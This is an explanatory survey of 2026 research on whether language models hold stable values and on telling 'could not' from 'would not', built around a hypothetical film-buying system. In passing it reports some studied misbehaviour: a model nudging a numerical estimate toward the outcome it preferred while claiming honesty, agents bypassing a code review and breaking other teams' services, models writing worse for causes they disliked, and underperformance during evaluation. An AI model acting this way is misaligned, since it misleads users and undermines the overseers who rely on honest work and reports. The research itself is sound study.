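A question with only two possible answers can make a model appear to have a preference when it has none. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Mind the Gap*, using 24 models and 16 values taken from developers' published principles, such as truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity. To collect stated preferences, they asked each model which of two values it put first. To collect revealed preferences, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Another model had created the dilemmas by expanding short questions, such as whether to lie to save a sick child, into detailed situations.

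Each method produced a ranking of the 16 values. Mahajan and colleagues compared the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. When models had to choose every time, the correlations varied widely, and Llama 3.1 405B scored about 0.2. When the researchers allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers to the abstract questions but still required a choice in the dilemmas, scores rose markedly across the models, with Llama 3.1 405B reaching about 0.7. When models could abstain in the dilemmas as well, many scores fell to zero or below.

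The same model could therefore seem to follow its stated values or to ignore them, depending on when it was free to abstain. The middle result is some evidence that models have values, because it suggests that their firmer stated preferences match their choices. The match was also closer for more capable models, with a correlation of 0.58 across the 16 models that had a published capability score.

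The correlation may have fallen to near zero only because too few answers were left to compare. Models abstained in 48.2% to 100% of the abstract comparisons, and some abstained in nearly all the dilemmas. Mahajan and colleagues left these abstentions out of the rankings. If a model abstains in 97% of the dilemmas, its ranking comes from only 90 decisions, fewer than the 120 pairs that 16 values form.

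"Depends" can also be the best answer. Someone who says that truthfulness sometimes outweighs protecting people has values, but no fixed order for them. The film-buying system's answer to whether nets matter more than films might reasonably depend on how many people still lack nets.

Another result counts against treating the stated rankings as the models' real values. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking as a standing instruction before the dilemmas. The instruction should have been easy to follow if the ranking described what the model already valued, but it rarely brought the model's choices closer to the ranking and often moved them further away, including for every Claude model.

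### Paying for a view

Hotel comforts, like restored films, are non-urgent goods. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked models to book rooms for a user who had left every decision to them. The rooms came from a 2015 study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel. They differed in view, floor, club access, mini-bar, smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which ranged from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. The researchers randomly paired the 480 possible rooms to make 240 choices.

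Reusens and colleagues used the choices to estimate how much each feature and each dollar mattered. Suppose a harbour view raises a room's utility by 0.6 and every extra HK$100 lowers it by 0.2. The model is then willing to pay HK$300 for the view. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave usable estimates, and they were generally willing to pay more than the human guests. Four smaller models did not. The recurring problems in the experiments with them were that they tended to pick whichever room came first and appeared to prefer higher prices. These models were left out, so the study's conclusions apply only to models whose choices made economic sense.

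The three remaining models were easy to influence. They would pay more for comforts if the user was on a business trip at the company's expense, and less if the user was a student travelling on a tight budget. Examples of expensive choices the user had made in the past also raised the estimates, and examples of cheap ones lowered them.

These shifts are poor evidence against stable values. The models were choosing for somebody else, and an assistant that consistently tried to please its user would spend more on the business traveller. Picking the first room on the list is better evidence, because the order of the rooms has nothing to do with what anyone wants. A good test of stability has to change things that should make no difference to the value in question.

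### Treats and ordinary purchases

A much larger experiment varied how a purchase was described. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models about 140,000 choices between standard and premium versions of 100 products. They were testing a theory of human choice in which a buyer first decides what kind of purchase this is, perhaps a luxury or a staple, and then pays more attention to quality or to price. The value of a product is

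u = α_Q · q − α_P · p

where q is quality, p is price and the two weights depend on the context. Suppose a fancy jar of jam scores 10 points higher for quality than a plain one and costs $4 more, and α_P is 1. With α_Q = 0.5 the fancy jam wins, because the extra quality is worth 5. With α_Q = 0.3 it is worth only 3, and the plain jam wins.

In one pair of prompts, the buyer either had just earned a small reward and felt that a treat was reasonable, or was making an ordinary, practical purchase. The treat version raised the rate of premium choices by 248%, which would take a rate of 20% to about 70%. In another pair, the buyer paid with either a gift card or money from a checking account, and the gift card raised the rate of premium choices by 36%.

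The gift card had a smaller effect than calling something a treat, but its effect is harder to reconcile with stable values. Calling something a treat comes close to saying that the buyer wants quality, so a model has good reason to choose a better product. But both payment prompts said the buyer would keep any unspent balance, so the gift card gave the model little reason to buy the better knife or the fancier jam.

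The models' choices were still orderly within each context. Doubling the premium product's price relative to the standard one reduced premium choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised them by 44. But the effect of context on these sensitivities varied. The theory predicts that a treat makes people less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Sun and colleagues could measure this for ten models, and only 26% of the model-prompt combinations showed both changes. Letting models reason first did not reliably make them less sensitive to context.

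When the occasion wasn't described, the models chose premium products at a rate much closer to the treat rate than to the practical one, so the plain wording wasn't a neutral baseline either. Someone who tested only that wording would probably conclude that the models liked expensive things, whereas the practical wording alone would make them look thrifty.

### People's preferences shift too

Sun and colleagues took their prompts from research on shoppers, whose choices also change with the type of shop and the method of payment. A person who buys fancy jam at a farm shop and plain jam at a convenience store cares about both taste and money, and the setting affects which one they think about. We don't usually conclude that such a person has no values, so instability alone doesn't prove that an agent has none.

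This comparison answers a bad argument against language models having values, but it doesn't show that they have them. Models and people can shift in the same direction for different reasons, as the results on price and quality suggest. We also know more about most people than how they shop. Someone who buys jam erratically may have looked after a disabled brother for twenty years, which would be strong evidence of what they care about. Few language models have a comparable history, so we have to rely more on short tests, and instability in those tests matters more.

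Some claims about a system's values require more stable choices than others. Suppose the operator words the monthly instruction in ten different ways without changing what it asks for. If the system spends between 20 and 40 units on films each time, it apparently gives weight to both films and nets, though exactly how it trades one off against the other is uncertain. If it spends anywhere from 0 to 90 units, an observer who says that it puts films before malaria is mostly describing the effect of the operator's wording.

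### Donation advice and test scores

Even a very stable preference may have little effect on what a model does. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), nearly all of 20 models liked questions about leisure best. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite kinds of question typically predicted that it would pick the favourite 97% of the time. But as in Mazeika and colleagues' experiment, the models did not have to give up anything to get what they preferred. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, which strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs in a word task but does not systematically favour men when choosing people for those jobs. The models that Abels and colleagues tested looked altruistic in one-off choices but much less so in games.

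In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models' preferences carry over to their behavior. They took 72 entities that a user might donate to and asked five unnamed leading models which entity each preferred in all 2,556 possible pairs. They then asked each model to rank 36 of the entities in one list. The two methods agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

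In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two entities to donate to. The advice correlated with the model's own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98, partly because the two questions are so similar. The request also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, and Slama and colleagues thought this might have given the models permission to use their own preferences. When they asked the models to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were still 0.80 to 0.91.

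The models were also more likely to refuse advice about entities they liked less, and three of them gave different reasons for refusing depending on how much they liked the entity. When these three refused to advise on their favourites, they nearly always said the decision was personal. For their least favourite entities, they said this only 51% to 61% of the time, and often said instead that they had to remain neutral.

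These results are the closest to the film-buying system's case because its job is to divide money. They suggest that if an operator asked such a model which causes it preferred and then gave it a budget, its stated preferences would predict its spending well. However, the models in this experiment only gave advice and had nothing of their own at stake.

The results were different when Slama and colleagues measured how well the models performed. The researchers gave the models 9,427 yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would help the user win money for a named entity. For two models, accuracy rose with preference for the entity (correlations of 0.55 and 0.64). One showed a weak tendency in the opposite direction, and two showed no clear relationship. Even for the model with the strongest correlation, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% for its least preferred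 entities to 89.5% for its favourites.

They then tried harder tasks, in which models used tools over several steps: 53 problems from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 16 from Cybench, a set of computer security challenges. Each model attempted every problem five times for each of its five most preferred and five least preferred entities. No model's success differed significantly between the two groups.

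That result rules out only large effects. On Cybench, each model had 400 attempts for its favourites and 400 for the others. Two sets of that size can easily differ by several percentage points by chance, so a half-point effect, like the one on the reading questions, would have been too small to detect. Slama and colleagues warned that this part of their study had little statistical power. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so their results provide little evidence about what a model would do if it deliberately worked towards its preferences.

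### Rewards that did not improve writing

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for a similar effect on the quality of writing. They asked seven models to choose between outcomes in four areas: lives saved in different religions, lives saved in different countries, animals saved, and political policies. They fitted utilities to the choices as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiments, reports that many of the rankings were sensible, such as elephants above cockroaches, but others were disturbing, such as people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe.

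The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry was the best. Each model wrote one version for an outcome it ranked highly and another for one it ranked low. A panel of three other models compared the two versions without being told which outcome each was written for.

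Across 8,400 pairs, the version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Larger differences in utility did not help, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays. Models wrote no better to save 1,000 human lives than when nothing was at stake.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether anything could change the quality of the models' writing. Telling the models how important it was to do well produced the better version 76.8% of the time, so the models had not already been doing their best. Calling the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled" produced the better version 61.2% of the time. When the prize would fund something harmful, the models' writing won only 40.5% of comparisons with their writing for a competition with no stated prize, even with refusals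 excluded.

They concluded that the preferences do not motivate models the way desires motivate people. The evidence supports this for the rewards they offered, but models wrote worse for harmful causes, which complicates the conclusion. In three of the four areas, even the low-ranked outcome was good, such as saving people from a less favoured country, so the comparison was often between a good result and a better one. Models may respond more strongly to the difference between good and bad, writing worse for causes they object to but no better for causes they admire. But developers probably trained models to resist harmful requests, so the poorer writing could be a weak form of refusal.

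### Trying again when a payment fails

In an appendix, *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from an experiment in which researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a Bitcoin wallet and told them to send 0.01 bitcoin to a recipient. The recipients included GiveWell, The Humane League (an animal welfare group), a coffee fund and the Chinese Communist Party. The tool for sending money always returned an error, and the researchers counted how many times a model tried before it gave up.

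They ran the task 50 times for each recipient, because the same model may stop after two attempts in one run and after ten in another. They also asked each model 50 times to rate, from 0 to 100, how much it would like a $10 donation to the recipient. The correlation between the average rating and the average number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini.

Betley and colleagues removed refusals before calculating the averages. A model that refuses makes no attempts, so including refusals would have confused willingness with persistence. All three models refused to send money to a charity linked to Hamas. GPT-5.5 refused every request to pay the Democratic National Committee and 47 out of 50 requests to pay the Trump campaign, which left only three runs for calculating its persistence in paying the campaign. Removing refusals doesn't remove milder reluctance.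 A model with doubts about a recipient might try twice and then check with the user, which would look like a lack of persistence.

In the "free choice" condition, the model could send the money to anyone it liked. Claude and Gemini tried hardest in this condition, even harder than when the researchers assigned them the recipients they tended to choose. In 68% of these runs, Gemini kept trying until it reached the researchers' 300-turn limit, after about 149 attempts. GPT-5.5's persistence under free choice ranked ninth among the 15 conditions. Betley and colleagues concluded that having the choice itself made Claude and Gemini more persistent. The film-buying system also chose its own recipients, so it might work hard to complete a payment to the film laboratory partly because it chose the laboratory, and only partly because it likes films.

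The correlations are suggestive but imprecise, because they compare only about 16 conditions for each model. If liking and persistence were unrelated, a correlation at least as far from zero as Gemini's 0.42 would occur about one time in ten, and one at least as far from zero as Claude's 0.62 about one time in a hundred. The limit on turns also cut off 12.5% of Gemini's runs, mostly in the conditions where it was most persistent, so its highest averages are too low. Betley and colleagues call the experiment exploratory.

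### Why persistence might follow preference when quality does not

One possible reason is that persistence magnifies small differences. After every error, the model decides again whether to continue. If it continues with probability c each time, it makes 1/(1 − c) attempts on average. A slight preference that raised c from 90% to 95% would therefore double the average from 10 attempts to 20. A model writing an essay doesn't face a similar series of decisions about whether to stop, and a slight preference might improve a few sentences without the judges noticing.

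Another experiment by Betley and colleagues fits this explanation. They asked models to estimate quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that the user would donate to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate exceeded a threshold. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was at most 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised this to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly saying it was being honest. Each revision was defensible, but the model stopped only once the good cause would get the money.

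Training may also leave models more freedom in deciding how often to retry a broken payment tool than in deciding how well to write. Developers reward good answers, so a model has a strong habit of writing well whoever benefits. Slama and colleagues suggest that this habit could hide the effect of preferences on performance. There is no such obvious standard for retries, since a model could reasonably stop after three attempts and report the problem, or try ten more times.

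Betley and colleagues' work on leisure activities also suggests that how much freedom a model has affects its choices. They asked models to pick one of two activities at random for a group of friends who could not agree. Without tools, the models' picks correlated with their own stated preferences, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.82. When the models could flip a simulated coin, the correlation fell to about zero. Most of the models may have been following their own tastes or picking what they thought would be better for the friends. Their ratings of the activities on these two measures were so similar that Betley and colleagues could not rule out the second explanation, and for Claude Opus 4.8 the friends' welfare explained the picks better.

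The experiments on writing and on payments differed in other ways. A successful payment would have sent money straight to the recipient, while a better essay would only have improved the chance of winning a competition that the model had little reason to believe was real. The payment recipients ranged from respected charities to political organisations, so some of the correlation may come from reluctance to help the least liked. Only Betley and colleagues tested the latest leading models. Giving the same models both tasks, with the same recipients, would be the clearest way to find out which difference matters.

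### Two meanings of finding no bias

Betley and colleagues warn that a model that shows no bias may be keeping its values out of its answers, or may not prefer one outcome to the other. For example, GPT models showed less bias than Claude models in the estimation task, but this could be because the GPT models had weaker preferences about where the donation went.

The second explanation is less likely to apply to Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, because they measured the models' preferences before testing whether those preferences affected the writing. But they measured preferences by making models choose between two outcomes, and Mahajan and colleagues found that many models abstain when they can. Some of the preferences that failed to improve the writing may have been weak or absent from the start.

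The operator of the film-buying system would face the same ambiguity. Suppose payments to the net supplier and the film laboratory both fail, and the system tries each one about eight times. It may value nets and films equally, or its values may have no effect on how often it retries. The operator could add a third failing payment, to a recipient that the system has consistently said it dislikes but would still agree to pay. If the system gives up after two attempts, the test can detect at least some preferences, and eight attempts for both nets and films would be evidence that it does not strongly favour either. If it tries eight times for the disliked recipient too, the operator cannot use the number of attempts to tell how it ranks films and nets.

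## How to tell whether an AI system could not or would not

Counting how often a system retries a payment treats effort as a sign of preference. Researchers can also test whether a system was unable or unwilling to do something by measuring the skills the task needs one at a time, changing the instruction while keeping the resources the same, or estimating the system's tendencies separately from its abilities. Each of these methods depends on assumptions, because behaviour alone cannot fully separate values from ability.

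### Measuring the component skills

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared how well a model did a task with how well it would have done if it had fully used its relevant skills. They defined goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measured it as

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (predicted − random)

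Here "actual" is the model's average result, "random" is the average result of choosing actions at random, and "predicted" is the best result the model's skills would allow. A score of 1 means the model used its skills fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

Suppose the operator tells the film-buying system to protect as many people from malaria as possible, and each unit spent on nets protects two people. Splitting the 100 units at random would protect 100 people on average. The system's estimates are slightly unreliable, so even at its best it would misallocate 10 units and protect 180 people. If it spends 70 units on nets and protects 140, it scores (140 − 100)/(180 − 100) = 0.5. If it protected 180, it would score 1 despite its mistakes, because it could not do better.

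Everitt and colleagues used virtual blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model was given three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure each block repeatedly, but each measurement was typically off by 10% of the block's height. Averaging four measurements halves that error, so a careful model should measure each block several times.

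To predict each model's best result, the researchers asked it to state the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers by adding similar errors to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, models had to arrange the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes they had to build the towers step by step while some of their actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupted them.

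Most of the eight models fell short of their predicted results on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then did not. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to decide which towers to build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their skills fully. The scores matter less than the method because all of these models are now old.

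Gemini 2.0 Flash's towers also improved when the researchers told it to "really go for it", and got worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement doesn't teach a model how to measure blocks, so the improvement suggests that part of the shortfall was not due to inability. But even with encouragement, the model did much worse than expected from its skills.

The method can misclassify a model in either direction. A model that has every component skill may not see how to combine them, and its poor planning would look like unwillingness. Everitt and colleagues checked the records and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though some tasks needed a hint that the first arrangement might not be the best. If a model also makes little effort on the small tasks, the method would predict too low a performance on the large task, and the model would seem to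 be doing its best there.

A low score also doesn't show what the model was pursuing instead. Developers may have trained it to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would discourage it from measuring a block ten times. If the film-buying system scored 0.5 at preventing malaria, it might value films, or it might have stopped looking for ways to use the last 30 units and paid them to the nearest available recipient.

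*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of its examples is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none. Wandering at random is as good as any other strategy there, so the mouse's movements do not reveal whether it wants cheese. In Everitt and colleagues' formula, the predicted and random results would be equal, and the score would be zero divided by zero. The same would happen if the operator tested the film-buying system's concern about malaria when the supplier had no nets.

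Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that a goal can be described in many ways. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A system that buys nets when told to prevent malaria may want to prevent malaria, save lives, or please its operator. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to discover a system's own goals. It matters less for Everitt and colleagues' comparison, because they give the model its goal and measure only how fully it uses its skills to achieve it.

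### Changing the instruction

Another approach is to give a system the same resources and ask it directly to do what it has not been doing. If it succeeds, it was able to do it.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested this with pairs of AI agents working on shared code. Each agent had its own tasks and could edit only the files it owned. An agent that needed a change to the other's file was supposed to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer became unavailable after the first two tasks. The file's owner could still make the change, although nobody had told it to help and it earned nothing for doing so.

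In one experiment, both agents were copies of OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna. Choudhury and colleagues gave the owner a limited number of turns for each task and, in one condition, also told it to help when possible.

| Owner's turns per task | Told to help? | Tasks with a favour |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | No | 86% |
| 8 | No | 43% |
| 4 | No | 0% |
| 4 | Yes | 87% |

The last row shows that four turns were enough, in most tasks, for an agent to do its own work and help as well. When instructed to help, agents with four turns did favours as often as they had with 15. Without that row, an observer might conclude from the first three that four turns were too few. The agents may still have been unable to help in some of the 13% of tasks where they did no favour even when instructed to.

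The result shows much less about the agents' values. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the agents put their own tasks first when turns were scarce, and the owners did complete 98% of those tasks in the four-turn condition without the instruction. But the agents may not have considered helping, or may have taken the tight limit as a sign to keep to their own work. The instruction would have changed their behavior under any of these explanations. It also gave them permission to help, so the increase might reflect obedience rather than concern for the other agent.

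Other instructions had large effects too. With 15 turns, telling agents to change only what their own task required reduced favours from 86% to zero. Telling them to send requests only to the reviewer reduced favours to 61%, and owners who had seen the requests in a shared channel volunteered all of these. Agents this easy to redirect are clearly able to help, but their usual behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do under a different instruction.

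Unwillingness to help is sometimes justified. The favours bypassed a review meant to protect other teams, and in some tasks the obvious change would break another team's service. Of the favours that GPT-6-Luna agents completed on those tasks, 43.9% caused such harm, although a safe alternative always existed. When the agents were told which code had caused earlier failures, the share fell to 20.7%, even though they did more favours. A penalty for causing harm reduced it to 24.1%.

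The agents could therefore have found safe alternatives more often than they did. Since information and a penalty both helped, the original harm could have come from ignorance, carelessness or indifference. Telling an agent what it broke gives it information, but also suggests that somebody cares.

A similar test for the film-buying system would be to tell it to spend all 100 units on nets, with the same software and number of turns. If it did, the operator would know it could have bought more nets. A direct instruction changes the system's beliefs, permission and orders all at once, so to learn why it had not bought more, the operator would have to change them one at a time.

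### Estimating tendencies alongside abilities

In the model that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use for tendencies, success is likeliest within a band and less likely on either side of it. Their full formula for the probability of success is

P = σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

As before, θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the limits of the band that suits the task, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The new terms are r, half the width of the band, and a′, which sets how steeply success falls off near the limits. If a is the ordinary steepness, then a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, so success falls off more steeply when the band is narrow. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes the probability of success 1 in the middle of the band.

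One example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so someone who wants the most money on average should take the second option. A very cautious chooser takes the $10, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500. Suppose higher θ means more caution, the band runs from −3 to 1, and a is 1. Then r is 2 and a′ is about 1.65. A chooser at −1, the middle of the band, always succeeds. A chooser at 1 succeeds about 54% of the time, and one at 3 succeeds only about 4% of the time, however good it is at arithmetic.

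The red and blue pots can be used as a test. Someone asks a system to pick the pot with more money, then swaps the colours and asks again. A system that cannot compare amounts and guesses will be right about half the time in both arrangements. A system that strongly prefers red will be right when the red pot is fuller and wrong when the blue one is. But a system that cannot compare amounts might also pick red out of habit, so the observer should separately ask it which pot contains more. If it always answers correctly but still picks the red pot with $100 over the blue one with $200, inability to compare the amounts is no longer a good explanation.

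Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four tendencies: preference for red or blue, attitude to risk, sociability, and readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. They wrote roughly 250 questions for each, keeping them easy so that a wrong answer would be more likely to reflect a tendency than a lack of ability. Another model, GPT-4.1, judged which range of tendencies suited each question. The researchers then looked for the value of θ that best explained which questions a system got right.

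Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also prompted twelve models to show each tendency to different degrees. In most cases the measured value followed the prompt closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9. Llama 3.2's readiness to answer beyond its knowledge also rose and fell with the prompt, but it stayed on the cautious side even when the prompt told the model to be overconfident. The researchers say the model either could not follow the prompt or resisted it. Their method measured the tendency but did not settle which explanation was right.

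If tendencies matter separately from abilities, including them should improve predictions of success. The researchers tested this on 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text. They first predicted each model's successes from the demands each question made on 18 kinds of ability, then added the question's demands on readiness to answer. The score for these predictions was how often they ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding readiness to answer raised the average score from 0.686 to 0.703 for models prompted to be cautious, and from 0.670 to 0.689 for models prompted to be overconfident.

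On six ordinary benchmarks, adding tendencies to the predictor made almost no difference when the researchers had trained it on other questions from the same benchmarks. On benchmarks the predictor had not seen, adding them raised the score by 0.019 on average, with improvements for ten of twelve models. These gains are small, but they support treating tendencies and abilities as separate. They do not show that the tendencies are values, since a habit would improve predictions just as well.

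The method also requires someone to decide what counts as success. In the pots task, finding more money counts as success because that is the task's aim. The film-buying system had no such aim, since its instructions were to spend the money as it saw fit. An observer would have to decide which splits were acceptable before calling 30 units on films "too much", and that decision is partly a moral judgment.

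### Incapacity that looks like virtue

Incompetence can make an AI system seem good, though people usually worry that it will make a system seem bad. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in AI agents that operate phones, using 700 moments from real phone use at which the next action could cause harm. For example, a user asks an agent to download a song, and the agent reaches a page that requires a paid subscription. Asking the user before paying is safe, and tapping the subscription button is unsafe. An agent that scrolls aimlessly avoids paying without showing any caution.

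Tang and colleagues therefore kept separate counts of safe actions, unsafe actions and failures to do anything useful. The table shows four of the eight agents they tested. The last column gives the share of actions that were safe, leaving out the failures.

| Agent | Score on ordinary phone tasks | Safe | Unsafe | Nothing useful | Safe share of useful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
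| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

AutoGLM looks slightly safer than Gemini if judged only by how often it did harm. It avoided unsafe actions 90.5% of the time but took the safe action only 19.0%. Claude and MobileAgent did about equally well on ordinary tasks, but when they did something relevant, MobileAgent was far more likely to choose the unsafe action. Across the eight agents, ability on ordinary tasks correlated strongly with doing anything useful (0.91) but only weakly with choosing safely (0.24).

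An experiment on 200 of the cases shows how an AI system can seem better behaved because it is less capable. When Tang and colleagues removed the screenshots, unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1% on average, but failures to do anything useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. That leaves safe actions, which fell from 51.7% to 18.9%. The safe share of useful actions hardly changed, going from about 80% to 82%, so the agents did less harm mainly because they did less overall.

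A useless action is not always a sign of inability. When Tang and colleagues changed the prompt to let agents act without asking whenever the user's instruction already authorised the action, Gemini's rate of useless actions rose from 30.0% to 46.5%, though its visual ability had not changed. They therefore treat this category as a description of behaviour and say it has no single cause.

A spending record can mislead in the same way. Suppose the film-buying system has never paid a fraudulent film laboratory. It may have recognised the frauds, or it may have tried to pay them and failed because it could not complete their order forms. In the second case, an operator would be wrong to credit it with honesty, because it might start paying them if a software update made the forms easier to use.

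### Poor allocation that looks like odd priorities

The opposite mistake is to infer a strange priority from poor budgeting. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning to solve with one shared budget. The budget limited how much text a model could produce or how many actions it could take with tools. Each budget was 20% or 80% of what the model used on such a set without a limit. Every correct answer was worth one point, so no problem mattered more than another.

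They also ran each problem separately at several budget levels, five times at each level. They used the success rates to work out how the model could have divided the shared budget to get the most correct answers. This best division beat the model's own in 71 of the 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and setting, and tied in the other. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 solved an average of 0.60 out of six programming problems without tools on the smaller budget, but would have solved 1.88 with the best division.

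That comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the best division relies on success rates they could not know in advance and favours problems on which they happened to be lucky. An equal split needs no such knowledge, and it still beat at least three of the six main models on the larger budget without tools. But this second comparison favoured the equal split, because Wang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any recorded attempt had succeeded within a sixth of the budget.

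The order of the problems gives stronger evidence of poor allocation, because it was random. Without tools, every model did worse on the sixth problem than on the first, at both budgets. On the smaller budget, the first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of the output that the researchers could assign to a particular problem, while an equal share would have been about 17%. The first problem took more because it came first, though someone who saw only the shares might conclude that a model cared about it most.

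When Wang and colleagues showed two of the models all six problems but asked them to solve only one, accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points, so having six problems in the prompt did not seem to be the main difficulty. When the models had tools and the smaller budget, their most common mistake was using too much of the budget on other problems. On the larger budget, several models more often stopped after making partial progress on a problem they had solved when given it alone.

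A rule that made DeepSeek-V4-Pro try every problem once before returning to any raised its programming score from 2.60 to 4.10 out of six, so it could evidently have solved more problems with the same budget. But the same rule lowered another model's abstract reasoning score, with Hy-3 falling from 1.22 to 0.48. A model that allocates its budget badly will therefore not necessarily improve when told how to allocate it.

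Wang and Xu (2026), in *AllocBench*, found that a model may budget sensibly in one setting and not in another. In an abstract game, a model saw 60 coloured balls one at a time and could keep three colours. Keeping a colour earned a point for that ball and for every later ball of the same colour. Three of the eight colours were common and five were rare, but the model was not told which. A second version used the same sequence but replaced the colours with types of mathematical problem, and the model could write three reusable scripts to solve them.

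A model that chooses a type the first time it appears risks wasting one of its three choices on a rare type. The percentages show how often models did this when they made a choice.

| Model | Coloured balls | Writing scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 100% |

With the balls, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that it was still gathering information and that it was too early to choose. With the problems, it said it would write a script for the first type it saw. Wang and Xu suspect that developers train models on unrelated coding problems, where a script is never useful again, and that this would give the models a habit of solving whatever is in front of them.

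Choosing at first sight was not an obvious mistake given what the models knew. If every possible mix of frequencies were equally likely, it would score 36.7 points on average, and waiting for a second appearance would score 37.0. On the sequences that Wang and Xu used, choosing at first sight scored 34.6 and waiting scored 43.0, partly because each sequence had a rare type among its first three items, which the models could not have known. Their change in behaviour is still informative, because they had waited when the same sequence appeared as coloured balls.

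Wang and Xu distinguish an ability that is absent from one that the setting suppresses. They say the four models in the table can allocate, but that the setting suppresses this ability. The models may instead have learned to wait in simple games but not when writing code. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, on the game with coloured balls, and its early choices fell from 74% to 6%. With mathematical problems as the items, the training made no clear difference to when the model committed its choices.

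This is a problem for Everitt and colleagues' method, which assumes that a skill shown in a small task is available in a larger one. If a model budgets well with coloured balls and badly with scripts, saying that it "would not" budget well with scripts may be as misleading as saying that it "could not". One could check this directly by telling the models to wait for a second appearance before writing a script. If they did so, they had the ability, though they might still have needed the reminder to use it.

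### Testing the 70/30 split

If more nets are available and would protect more people, an operator could investigate the film-buying system by combining these methods and running each test several times with the same software and number of turns. None of these methods would work on a system that deliberately hid its ability, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites research on models underperforming during evaluation.

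1. Ask the system to do the parts of the job separately: find the price of nets, estimate how many people another 30 units would protect, and send 100 units to one payee. If it succeeds reliably, the operator can rule out a lack of these skills. If it fails at any of them, the original spending is not yet evidence of unwillingness.

2. Tell it to protect as many people from malaria as possible with the 100 units. If it spends everything on nets, it was able to do so, and the original split had some other cause. If it passed the first test but still spends 30 units on films, it may be unable to combine its skills, or it may be resisting the instruction.

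3. Tell it to restore as many films as possible. If it still spends 70 units on nets, a love of films is a poor explanation for the original split, and a fixed spending rule is a better one. If it now spends everything on films but would not spend everything on nets in the second test, the operator can rule out a general inability to put all the money into one cause. Resistance to giving up films becomes more likely.

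4. Go back to the original instruction to spend the money as it sees fit. In some runs, add the facts about nets, and in others add that it may give everything to one cause. If the facts alone move the last 30 units to nets, the system probably lacked information or had not thought about it. If the permission alone does so, it probably believed that it had to support both causes. Either result would count against a settled preference for spending those units on films.

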